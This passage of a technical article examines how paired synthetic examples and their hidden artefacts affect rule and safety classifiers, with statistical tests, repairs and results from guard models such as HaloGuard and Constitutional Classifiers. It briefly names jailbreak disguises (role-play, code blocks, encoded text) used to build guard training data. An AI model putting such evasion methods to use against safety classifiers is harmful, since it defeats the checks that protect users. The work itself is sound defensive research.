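Both kinds of pair helped with edits of their own type but did worse than ordinary examples on other types. Pairs in which people had replaced whole phrases, a much broader type of edit, did better than ordinary examples on both replaced and inserted words. When Joshi and He added one type of edit after another while keeping the total at 1,400, accuracy on sentences from another collection rose.

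The edits also made an existing artefact worse. People often turn a sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", and contradictions made up a larger share of the sentences with a negation in the edited data than in the original. On sentences that contained a negation but contradicted nothing, the classifier trained on pairs scored 55.7%, while one trained on ordinary examples scored 63.3%. Many different people wrote those edits, and a single model working from a single prompt would probably vary its edits even less.

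A team therefore needs pairs for each exception to its rule as well as for each condition. For the dose rule, for example, some pairs should change a dose into the contents of a package.

### Counting words

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for finding words that predict the label too well. The test is based on the strict principle that no single word should reveal the answer in a task that requires understanding language. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a reader who understands the language doesn't classify a review by that word alone.

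They model the origin of artefacts as selective rejection. Suppose a writer drafts texts in which a word is equally common under both labels, but discards each compliant draft containing the word with probability *r*. Among the texts that remain and contain the word, the violating share is

$$P(\text{violating} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share is 50% when *r* = 0, 67% when *r* = 0.5, and 100% when *r* = 1. The formula doesn't include the number of texts, so adding more from the same writer won't change the share. A generator that tends to avoid figures in compliant texts has the same effect.

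To test a word, count the *n* texts that contain it and the share *p̂* of them with one of the labels, then compute

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, here 0.5. In the invented data, "pharmacist" occurs in 400 texts, of which 65% are compliant, so *z* is 0.15 / 0.025 = 6.0. "Tablets" is just as lopsided, with 65% violating, but it occurs in only 20 texts and its *z* is 1.3, which could easily be chance.

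When a team tests thousands of words, some will have a high *z* by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 5,000 words and two labels, there are 10,000 tests, and keeping the overall risk at 1% requires a *z* above about 4.75. At that threshold, a word that appears in 25 texts counts as an artefact only if nearly all of those texts have the same label, while a word that appears in 10,000 texts counts if at least 52.4% of them do.

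The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but the two halves of a pair are not. McNemar's test is better here because it counts only the pairs in which one half has the word and the other doesn't. For "pharmacist" there are 140 such pairs, and the compliant half has the word in 130 of them, which raises *z* from 6.0 to 10.1.

Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by people, and found far more skewed words than earlier studies had reported, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there". The skew also affected a trained model. When given a single word, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability on average if the word was strongly associated with that label in the data. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

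For a rule classifier, a high *z* is only a reason to check a word more closely. "Milligrams" should be more common in violations of the dose rule, because stating an amount is part of what the rule forbids. There is no such reason for "pharmacist" to be more common. A person who knows the rule has to decide which flagged words are relevant to it.

Gardner and colleagues also recommend that edits flip the label only about half the time, which seems to count against contrastive pairs. They compared two of the contrast sets from 2020. In the yes/no questions, edits flipped the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word was significantly skewed afterwards. In the film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews had about as many skewed words as the originals.

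But this analysis covers only the edited texts. If 70% of the original reviews with a certain word are positive and the edits flip every label without touching the word, 30% of the edited reviews with that word are positive. Across both sets, the share is 50%. The advice therefore matters most when a team trains on the edited texts alone, or when all the source texts have the same label. In the dose data, every source text is compliant and every edited text is violating, so any trace of editing predicts the label. Adding edits that keep the label fixes this.

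### Cues that come from the generator

A model that writes thousands of texts from one prompt repeats itself, and some of the patterns it repeats depend on the label the text is meant to have.

| Cue | How it gets into the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | One label comes from real texts and the other from the generator. | The compliant replies come from the chatbot's logs, and another model wrote the violations. |
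| Hedges and disclaimers | The generator adds caution when it writes a compliant text. | "Please consult a professional" appears only in compliant replies. |
| Length | Adding or explaining something takes more words than leaving it out. | Violations average 18 words and compliant texts 11. |
| Stock phrases | The generator returns to the same easy solution. | Half the violations contain "three times a day". |
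| Words from the prompt | The generator copies the example it was given. | "500 mg" is the most common dose because the prompt mentions it. |
| Identity terms | The generator removes an insult together with the group it was aimed at. | Under a rule against hate speech, "Muslim" or "gay" becomes a sign of a violation. |

A classifier that has learned to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate will block people who mention their own religion or sexuality, so the compliant version of a hateful post should still name the group.

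Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, measured how strong such habits can be. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that people had received when they wrote SNLI. For each photo caption, the writer produces one sentence that must be true, one that may be true and one that must be false. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers on the new sentences without the captions. Nobody can tell whether "Two women are swimming in a pool" is true of a photo without knowing what it shows, so a classifier should do little better than guessing, which is right 33% of the time.

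A classifier based on BERT reached 72% on the human-written sentences, compared with 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 false sentences. Several giveaway words, such as "Someone" and "catch" for Llama, came from the examples in the prompt.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, found that a simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each model-written set but barely beat guessing on SNLI, the human-written set. The researchers also checked 300 labels from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4's set therefore had both the most accurate labels and the strongest artefacts. All three generators date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more, but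 accurate labels alone wouldn't show that they do.

These sentences were composed freely. Small edits show less of a model's style, as Xin (2026) reports in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*. The study examines 700,000 multiple-choice problems whose right answers are passages from real documents and whose wrong answers a language model wrote. Xin trained a classifier to separate the two using five statistics that ignore meaning, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUC was 0.58 on mathematics and science and 0.42 on computer code. In all ten code problems that Xin read, the wrong answer was the right one with a single symbol changed, such as "<" to ">", which shows almost none of the model's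 style.

### Tests to run before training

All these tests require both halves of a pair to be in the same set, either training or test. They also need the full dataset, or at least several thousand pairs, because rare patterns don't show up in a small sample.

One way to check for false cues is to train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on counts of single words and look at the words with the largest weights. This list is more useful than the classifier's score, which is hard to interpret by itself because some words are part of the rule. The list should contain few surprises.

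The violating half of a pair should be the longer one in close to 50% of cases, so that length doesn't reveal the label. This can be checked by counting. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of replies graded from cold to warm, in which the warmest version was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. Word count alone identified the correct grade out of three 48.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

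*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) uses six such features: the number of negations, whether the text opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how often words repeat. The paper applies the test to pairs of true and false answers from published benchmarks. On HaluEval, a benchmark of invented facts, the test had an AUC of 0.973 without using the questions, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with false ones written by a model, the AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710, so matching the lengths would have removed only part of the problem.

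The **edited-words-only test** gives a classifier just the words that differ between the two halves of a pair, such as "500 mg". If the classifier still gets nearly every label right, the labels in this data can be predicted without the context. That is a bad sign for the dose rule, because "500 mg" breaks the rule after "amoxicillin" but not after "vitamin C". The test detects the narrow edits that Joshi and He warn about.

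One check is to train a classifier to separate the generator's texts from real ones, using only compliant texts so that it can't rely on the forbidden content. If it succeeds, and the generator wrote a larger share of one label's texts than of the other's, a model can use authorship to predict the label.

A classifier trained on texts from one generator can be tested on texts from another. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the classifier relied on habits of the first generator. Proebsting and Poliak ran this test on their classifiers that never saw the captions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

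| Trained on | Tested on people | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences fell from 96% to 68% when tested on Mistral's, so much of what it had learned was specific to GPT-4. But 68% is still twice the rate expected from guessing. Some of the same artefacts appear in text from different generators and from people, so a classifier that relies only on artefacts can still score well on another generator's text. A small drop on this test is therefore weak evidence that the data is free of false cues.

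A classifier that takes the rule as part of its input can also be tested on the text alone. If the data pairs each text with some rules it breaks and some it doesn't, the classifier should score close to chance on this test.

### Why passing the tests proves little

Each test looks for a cue that somebody thought of, and cues can hide in combinations. Suppose the generator's wording and punctuation happen to vary like this:

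| | Ends with a full stop | No full stop |
|---|---|---|
| **"The usual dose"** | violating | compliant |
| **"The normal dose"** | compliant | violating |

If the four kinds are equally common, "usual" and the full stop each appear equally often under both labels. Neither cue therefore shows up in word counts or *z* scores, but a classifier that combines the two gets every text right. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in this way by adding one code word to each of the two sentences in an SNLI example. The two code words together determined the label, so a classifier needed both sentences to do better than chance.

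They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. In one of them, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction". A camera doesn't rule out crying, but people in photo captions usually smile at one.

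Removing the cues that a test finds may also leave many others in place. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. Removing duplicates and a tag that named the source lowered a simple classifier's F1 score by only 0.012, to about 0.98. The classifier still reached 0.93 when trained on 2% of the training articles. The real and fake articles differ in their overall writing style, so deleting a short list of words would not have fixed the collection.

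Failing a test doesn't prove harm either, because a classifier may ignore a cue it could have used. Xin checked whether a classifier used such cues by training one small model on the original multiple-choice problems and another on a version in which a language model had rewritten all the answers, right and wrong. Xin then tested both on questions with one wrong answer in its original form and a rewritten right answer. The mix of styles should have affected the first model more if it had learned to prefer or avoid a certain style. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second. But training was very short, and each model had only one run. Both scored between 19% and 30% on questions with four options, so they had hardly learned the task, and the result is weak evidence about a classifier trained for longer.

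The most direct way to test whether a trained classifier uses a suspected cue is to change the cue and keep the label. A team can convert "500 mg" to "five hundred milligrams" in its test texts, or add "please ask your pharmacist" to violations that still state a dose, and count how many of the classifier's answers change. A language model can make the changes for cues of style. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) shows that models can shift the sentiment and vocabulary of a news text on request without altering whether it is true. This test still covers only the cues on the team's list.

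### Repairs

Pruning is the simplest repair because it requires no new text. Namjoo and colleagues remove the pair that most strengthens the overall difference in surface features, retrain their six-feature test, and repeat until its AUC falls below a chosen limit. They then restore any pair that doesn't push the AUC back over the limit. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528 but removed 314 of 790 pairs. Pruning also can't supply missing examples. If every violation in the original set contains a digit, every violation left after pruning will too.

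The generator can remove the difference in authorship by rewriting the compliant halves too, without changing their label. "The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you" might become "You'll find the usual dose of amoxicillin on your pharmacist's label". The rewritten version should replace the original. If both stay in the dataset, real text still appears only under the compliant label, and a classifier could learn to mark anything that resembles it as compliant, including real violations.

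Rewriting can make labels wrong. For the code problems, Xin allowed only changes to variable names, layout and comments, because a general paraphrase might have repaired the planted error. Paraphrasing "two tablets" as "a small dose" would similarly remove a violation, so the labels on the rewritten halves need to be checked again.

Using several generators reduces the effect of each one's quirks, provided that each generator's share of the examples is the same for both labels. But it doesn't remove quirks the generators have in common, such as "outdoors", which was a giveaway word for all three models in Proebsting and Poliak's study. Changing the examples in the prompt from call to call takes less effort, and it stops one example's words from spreading through the whole dataset.

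*HaloGuard 1.0* combines several ways of removing false cues. Its developers based the style of each pair on a real prompt and had a model rewrite some of the texts to sound more human. The generator's texts tended to be about one length category longer than requested, so the developers requested shorter ones and kept very short prompts from being expanded. They also used attackers' methods, such as role-play, code blocks and encoded text, to disguise prompts. They applied these equally to harmful and harmless prompts, so that an encoded message is no more likely to be harmful than a plain one.

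A series of checks then compares each label with the content, rejects prompts labelled harmless that contain usable instructions for causing harm, and removes refusals, disclaimers and nearly empty texts. A judge model rewrites prompts that no longer fit their category. The developers record everything these checks reject or rewrite, because repeated failures in one category suggest that the rule or the generation prompt is faulty.

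A check can create a new cue if it treats the two labels differently. HaloGuard's developers used a second model to check that translations of harmful prompts kept their harmful intent, but they didn't use it on translations of harmless prompts. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that their other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. If they had kept using it, nearly all the remaining Amharic prompts would have been harmless, and the classifier could have learned to pass anything in Amharic. The developers turned the check off for Amharic and other African languages where it was unreliable.

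They also keep a prompt, its harmless twin, all disguised versions and all translations on the same side of the training/test split. If a French translation were in the training data and the English original in the test data, the classifier could get the original right by recognising its content. Separating twins can instead lower the classifier's score, because a classifier that has memorised one twin will tend to give the other, nearly identical one the same label, which is wrong. This may explain why Xin's classifier did worse than guessing on code. The version that could memorise individual examples had an AUC of 0.42, while a simpler one that couldn't had 0.50.

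HaloGuard's developers now translate both halves of each pair, but they have only partly removed non-Latin script as a false cue. In their multilingual evaluation, the smaller of the two released models still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages. They attribute this partly to the low share of harmful training prompts in the first two groups (29% and 30%, compared with 45% in English). But the share is even lower in the mostly European group (27%), so the balance of labels can't be the main cause.

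## What the pairs do for the trained classifier

Pairs are worth making only if a classifier trained on them makes fewer mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant texts that a classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of violating texts that it misses. New training data can lower one rate while raising the other, and a single score such as F1 can hide this.

### Rules the classifier has not seen

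*Shieldstral* compares two versions of its classifier, one trained on public data sets and the other on the same data plus the 4.4 million generated samples. It tests both on pairs of texts showing neighbouring kinds of harm, drawn from 52 narrow categories that are named and grouped differently from those used in training.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate (calculated) |
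|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | about 9% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | about 50% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | about 13% |

The last column can be worked out from the other results. Before any safety training, the model answered "no" to every question and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer must be "yes" for about 62% of the examples.

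The generated data raised F1 by 23 points, but much of the gain came from the model answering "yes" more often. A program that always answered "yes" would score about 77% on this set, well above the model trained on public data. With the generated data, the model found nearly all the violations but also flagged about half of the texts that showed only a neighbouring harm. Recall minus the false-positive rate, which measures how well the model tells the two apart, rose only from about 37 points to 45. The extra "yes" answers may arise because each rewrite supplies one "no" example but several "yes" examples, since a program adds a question for every broader category above the narrow one.

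The developers fixed most of this by merging the weights of three models: the model trained on all the data (60%), the one trained on public data (30%) and a general instruction-following model (10%). Recall minus the false-positive rate then reached about 73 points. On Aegis 2.0, a standard safety benchmark, the generated data had lowered F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%, and merging raised it to 88.0%. The generated examples evidently contained useful information that the unmerged model used badly, at least at the fixed threshold of 0.5.

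The same language models wrote this validation set and the generated training data, so some of the 23-point gain may come from the classifier learning their style. The merged model scored 91.3% on the final test set, which came from different language models. This suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on one generator's style. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times as large, scored 94.1%, but it writes out its reasoning before each answer and is much slower. The developers compared training with and without generated data only on the validation set, so the size of the gain on text from other models is unknown.

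### One small classifier for each rule

Mazza and Levi trained a separate classifier for each of four rules, each on 1,000 synthetic examples from GPT-5-mini. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on a test set that people labelled or edited, then on a synthetic test set whose labels a person verified.

| Classifier | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
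| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52 / 60 | 70 / 85 | 52 / 53 | 80 / 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 96 / 93 | 87 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 89 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 92 / 88 | 80 / 95 | 87 / 91 | 79 / 95 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90 / 90 | 82 / 97 | 80 / 58 | 85 / 97 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94 / 90 | 87 / 98 | 92 / 93 | 73 / 94 |

Fine-tuning helped GPT-4.1-nano on every rule, most of all on repeated messages and research plans, where it had been close to guessing. The research plan result is especially good evidence because the violating plans are faulty copies of the compliant ones, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by subject.

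The paper's stronger claim, that the small models consistently beat much larger ones, needs qualifying. On the human test sets, the best fine-tuned model tied with GPT-5-mini on privacy and led it by one or two points on repeated messages and plans. Those test sets contain 112 to 164 texts, so a two-point lead is about three texts. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than GPT-4.1 on both privacy and health. The experiment does show that a model cheap enough to run on every message can roughly match the model that wrote its training data.

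On health advice, the fine-tuned model scored 89% and GPT-5-mini scored 73%, although GPT-5-mini had written the training examples. A classifier can apparently outperform the model that wrote its training examples when that model writes clear examples of each label but applies a different cutoff when judging texts it didn't write.

### Why synthetic test sets flatter

The best health classifier misclassified 1% of the synthetic texts and 11% of the human-labelled ones. A team that tested it only on the synthetic texts would have expected about a tenth of its actual error rate on the human-labelled ones.

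Most of the difference seems to come from the test sets themselves. Either the synthetic health texts were easier, or their labels fitted the written rule better. The classifier could also have learned the generator's habits, because Mazza and Levi made the test texts with a procedure similar to the one for the training data, though with different starting texts and different kinds of case. But GPT-4.1-nano already did 11 points better on the synthetic health texts before fine-tuning, and the gap was 10 points afterwards. The gap was 12 points for GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the synthetic data, and 21 for GPT-5-mini.

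Both are likely. A generator told to produce health advice writes text that it would itself classify as health advice, and a model built in a similar way will usually classify it the same way. If a check then discards the texts on which judges disagree, fewer borderline cases remain. Real messages also contain things that nobody put in a prompt, such as half-finished sentences and remarks that make sense only in context. The people who labelled an older benchmark may also have used a slightly different definition from the one in the prompt, so some correct answers would be counted as errors.

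The repeated-messages rule is an exception, since the fine-tuned models did slightly worse on the synthetic texts. That rule depends mainly on counting similar messages, so it may be less open to interpretation. The human test set for this rule also started from DynaGuard's dialogues, which a model had written. A test set with human labels may still contain model-written text, so a team should check who wrote the texts as well as who labelled them.

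For the dose rule, a synthetic test set is still useful for quickly comparing two versions of a prompt. It shouldn't be the source of the error rate that the team reports to whoever decides whether to deploy the classifier.

### How harmless examples help catch attacks

Compliant examples can reduce false positives, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they also help a classifier catch more violations. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. They listed forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and had a language model generate examples from both lists.

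The researchers then retrained the classifiers without the examples from the permitted list, but kept a fixed pool of other harmless texts. Including the permitted-list examples improved attack detection by over 40%. This happened because they chose the threshold that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 5% on single questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

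Suppose a classifier has seen few harmless chemistry questions and gives 5% of harmless texts a score above 0.9. If the team can flag no more than 5% of harmless texts, it has to set the threshold at 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on better harmless examples means that only 5% of harmless texts score above 0.4, the team can lower the threshold to 0.4 and block the same attack, even though its score hasn't changed.

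The experiment provides less evidence about how close the harmless examples should be to the violations. Sharma and colleagues sorted the categories into harmless chemistry, harmless subjects other than chemistry, and harmful subjects other than chemistry, which these classifiers were supposed to let through. Removing any of the three groups reduced performance, and no group was the most important for both the input and output classifiers. Harmless chemistry didn't stand out, which suggests that hard negatives aren't the only useful examples. In preliminary experiments, some harmless examples made the classifiers worse because they were too similar to the forbidden categories and added noise. Pairs whose labels fail to flip could cause the same problem.

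The finished system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from ordinary use. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Its false positives depended heavily on the subject. It flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test but 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of detection, so the mistakes seem to come partly from a lack of chemical knowledge, which more pairs might not supply.

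### The error rates of a guard trained on harmless twins

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses pairs more extensively than any other published guard. Across seven English benchmarks, its smaller model had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. For the larger model, the paper gives rates of 4.7% and 7.7% in one place but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. The average F1 score was 90.9% for the smaller model and about 92% for the larger one, compared with 87% for the best of the other open guards in the comparison.

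Violations are rare in most applications, so even a false-positive rate of 4.3% can make most flags wrong. If 100 of 10,000 requests break a rule, a guard with the smaller model's error rates catches about 90 of them and also flags about 426 harmless requests, which means more than four out of five flags are wrong. The harmless side of the pairs therefore matters a great deal in practice, and F1 on a benchmark with many violations is a poor guide to how many users will have harmless requests flagged.

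The error rates also vary by benchmark. On the English part of PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts and missed 0.3% of harmful ones. The false-alarm rate rose sharply while the miss rate fell, so the difference may come from where the threshold sits relative to the prompts' scores in each benchmark.

The developers argue that labelling errors in the benchmarks inflate the number of missed violations. They reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors against their own rules and judged the benchmark label wrong in 731 cases. One prompt labelled harmful was a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". By their count, 77% of the apparent misses were labelling errors, compared with 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

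The paper treats the corrected figures as conservative, which is doubtful. The developers reviewed only cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark. If the benchmark wrongly labels a joke as harmful and the guard also flags it, the guard's answer counts as correct and nobody reviews it. A fair correction would also require reviewing a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

Some of the guard's lead may also come from training on text that resembles the benchmarks. The real prompts that guided the generator's style include the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, and the test portions of all three are among the seven benchmarks. On WildGuard's test set, the smaller model led the best competitor by 7 points. Training on text in the style of the expected traffic is sensible, but a team whose users write differently from the people in these datasets may not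 see the same lead.

### How much generated text to add

Meisheri and colleagues, who rewrite only the offending passages of advertisements and comments, report gains of up to 6.3 points in PRAUC. PRAUC summarises precision at every level of recall, so it doesn't depend on one threshold and suits rare violations. They also found that the benefit peaks at a proportion of rewritten text that differs from task to task.

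*CREST* (2023) found a similar limit when adding generated edits to a collection of film reviews. Edits equal to 4% of the collection improved a classifier's accuracy on every outside test set and helped more than human edits did. At 85%, accuracy on those sets had begun to fall.

A peak is plausible, partly because the method of Meisheri and colleagues turns violations into compliant texts. Each addition makes violations a smaller part of the data, so a classifier may rarely flag anything. Generated text can also reduce the share of real text, with its spelling mistakes and odd phrasing. For the dose rule, a team could train on several mixtures, with perhaps 5%, 20% and 50% generated text, and choose between them using real messages that people have labelled. The team shouldn't assume that the best share for film reviews or advertisements is also best for the dose rule. A team without any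 real violations has fewer mixtures to choose from.

The model that writes the edits matters, as well as the number of edits. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) tested this with four versions of Llama 2 and classifiers that had only a handful of labelled examples. Without generated edits, average accuracy on two sets of film reviews was 60.2%. Edits from the two versions trained to follow instructions raised it to 68.7% and 71.0%. Edits from the two versions without that training lowered it to 58.2% and 56.9%, and the larger of these two lowered it more. They probably did worse because they more often failed to produce text with the requested label.

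Variety probably matters too. *CATfOOD* (2023) used language models to write altered questions and passages for training small question-answering models. These examples improved performance on six unfamiliar data sets, and more varied examples helped more. Mazza and Levi found the same for their rules. Accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of specific kinds of case the generator worked from, then levelled off.

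### Equal numbers of edited and ordinary examples

Most of these comparisons give one classifier more data than the other. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, removed that advantage. They used the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and trained the language model RoBERTa on three sets:

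- 1,700 original examples
- 8,300 examples, consisting of those originals and their edited versions
- 8,300 ordinary examples without edits, drawn five times to reduce the effect of chance

Huang and colleagues tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task that draws on more varied sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 original examples helped, but the model trained on the edited set did no better than one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. It did worse than both other models when a program added "and false is not true" to sentences, which doesn't change the right answer. They suspect this was caused by the link between negation and contradiction that Joshi and He later measured.

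The edited set had 42,500 distinct sequences of four words, and the ordinary set of the same size had 60,200. A minimal edit repeats most of its source text, so a pair gives the classifier less information about the range of texts it will have to classify. An earlier study by Khashabi and colleagues had reached a similar result for yes/no reading questions, where edited questions were no better than new ones if both cost the same to collect.

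This is good evidence that pairs don't always help, but it doesn't show whether they help rule classifiers. The inference task already had hundreds of thousands of ordinary labelled examples, whereas real violations of a new rule may not exist. The results also differ between tasks. When tested on product reviews, most classifiers trained with Kaushik and colleagues' edits beat those trained on the same number of original film reviews, probably because the edits removed strong false cues such as genre. Pairs may help a classifier in the same way if real examples for its rule contain an equally strong false cue, such as the name of a medicine.

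Other kinds of synthetic data also help. In *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), a team at Capital One had a language model write new versions of harmful prompts without changing their labels. The method rejects versions that are too similar to the original, which is the opposite of a minimal edit. The team reports that the new examples significantly improved guard classifiers on two public data sets. Some of the benefit credited to pairs may therefore come just from having more, and more varied, examples of violations.

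### Errors that more data does not remove

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) examines what a small classifier learns from labels supplied by a language model. Each data set had several versions with the same texts, one with the original reference labels and the others with labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa classifiers in percent, averaged over five training runs.

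| Training labels | Film reviews | Product types | Political manifestos | Hateful and offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 93.8 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 91.1 |
| 7-billion model | 93.0 | 92.7 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| 3-billion model | 93.3 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 86.9 |
| 7-billion model, unstable labels replaced | 93.5 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 |

Performance on film reviews fell only slightly. The tweet task is the closest to rule enforcement, and accuracy understates the drop there because some labels are rare. The F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each label, fell from 75.2 to 56.5 with labels from the 7-billion-parameter model. The classifiers also became less consistent between runs. With reference labels, 88.5% of the tweets got the same answer in all five runs, compared with 77.5% for labels from the 7-billion model and 47.4% for those from the 3-billion model.

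Adding more texts with model-made labels stopped helping earlier than adding texts with reference labels. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the expected error into two parts. Let *P* be the correct probabilities of the labels for each text, *P*<sub>S</sub> the probabilities implied by the model's labels, and *P̂* those the classifier learns. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

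$$\text{Error} \approx \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\bigr]$$

More data shrinks the second part, because the classifier learns to reproduce the labels it was given, but doesn't change the first. If a generator consistently treats melatonin as outside the British dose rule, another 10,000 pairs will reinforce that mistake in the classifier.

Lu and Smith asked the 7-billion-parameter model for each label several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels where its answers changed. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on three of the data sets, as the last row of the table shows.

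The labelling models were small even for 2025, and current ones should make fewer errors. Labelling an existing text is also a different task from writing one to fit a label. But the formula applies to any source of labels, including a rewriting prompt, and it is a reason to spend money on finding systematic errors before generating more text.

### Separating pairing from everything else

The published results differ in what they can say about pairing itself, as opposed to more data or a better generator.

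| Work | Comparison | Does it isolate pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| *Shieldstral* | With and without generated data | No. The generated data also adds millions of examples and new questions. |
| Mazza and Levi | Before and after fine-tuning | No. They generate each case separately, not in pairs. |
| Meisheri and colleagues | Gains from adding rewrites | No. Rewrites also change the amount of data and the balance of labels. |
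| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Against other guards | No. The models, rules and data all differ. |
| Sharma and colleagues | With and without generated harmless examples | No. It isolates the harmless examples, but not their match with violations. |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal numbers of edited and ordinary examples | Yes, for human edits on an inference task. |

An experiment on the dose rule could fill the gap. *CORE* (2022) set a useful precedent by comparing generated edits with the same number of added ordinary examples. Here both sides should come from the same generator, since ordinary violations are scarce. The team starts with 2,000 compliant replies that name a prescription medicine, has the generator write a violating version and a compliant paraphrase of each, and has people check the labels. It then builds three training sets of 2,000 texts:

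| Training set | 1,000 violating texts | 1,000 compliant texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Rewrites of replies 1 to 1,000 | Paraphrases of replies 1 to 1,000 |
| Split pairs | Rewrites of replies 1 to 1,000 | Paraphrases of replies 1,001 to 2,000 |
| Unmatched | Rewrites of replies 1 to 1,000 | Paraphrases of replies on any subject |

The team first shuffles the 2,000 replies, so medicines are about equally common under both labels in the split pairs. Comparing the split pairs with the unmatched set shows how much matching the subject helps. Comparing the pairs with the split pairs shows whether having both versions of the same reply also helps. The split pairs have more variety because they contain twice as many source texts, so this second comparison measures the benefit of an exact match minus the harm from repeating each source text.

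People who haven't seen the generated data should write the test set or select it from real conversations, and at least two others should label it blind. The test set needs plenty of hard negatives, such as doses of vitamins and the contents of packages, as well as unusual violations such as "Take two of the pink ones at breakfast". With 500 compliant and 500 violating texts, a measured false-positive rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

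The team should train at least five classifiers on each set, because results can vary between runs as much as Lu and Smith found. It should report both error rates at the usual threshold of 0.5. It should also set each classifier's threshold on separate human-labelled texts so that it flags 5% of the compliant ones, then compare how many violations each misses on the test set. Without this second comparison, a training set that merely makes the classifier more likely to answer "yes", as the generated data did in *Shieldstral*, could look like an improvement.

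If split pairs train the classifier as well as whole pairs do, a team filtering its data can keep the good half of a pair when the other half fails a check, instead of discarding both.
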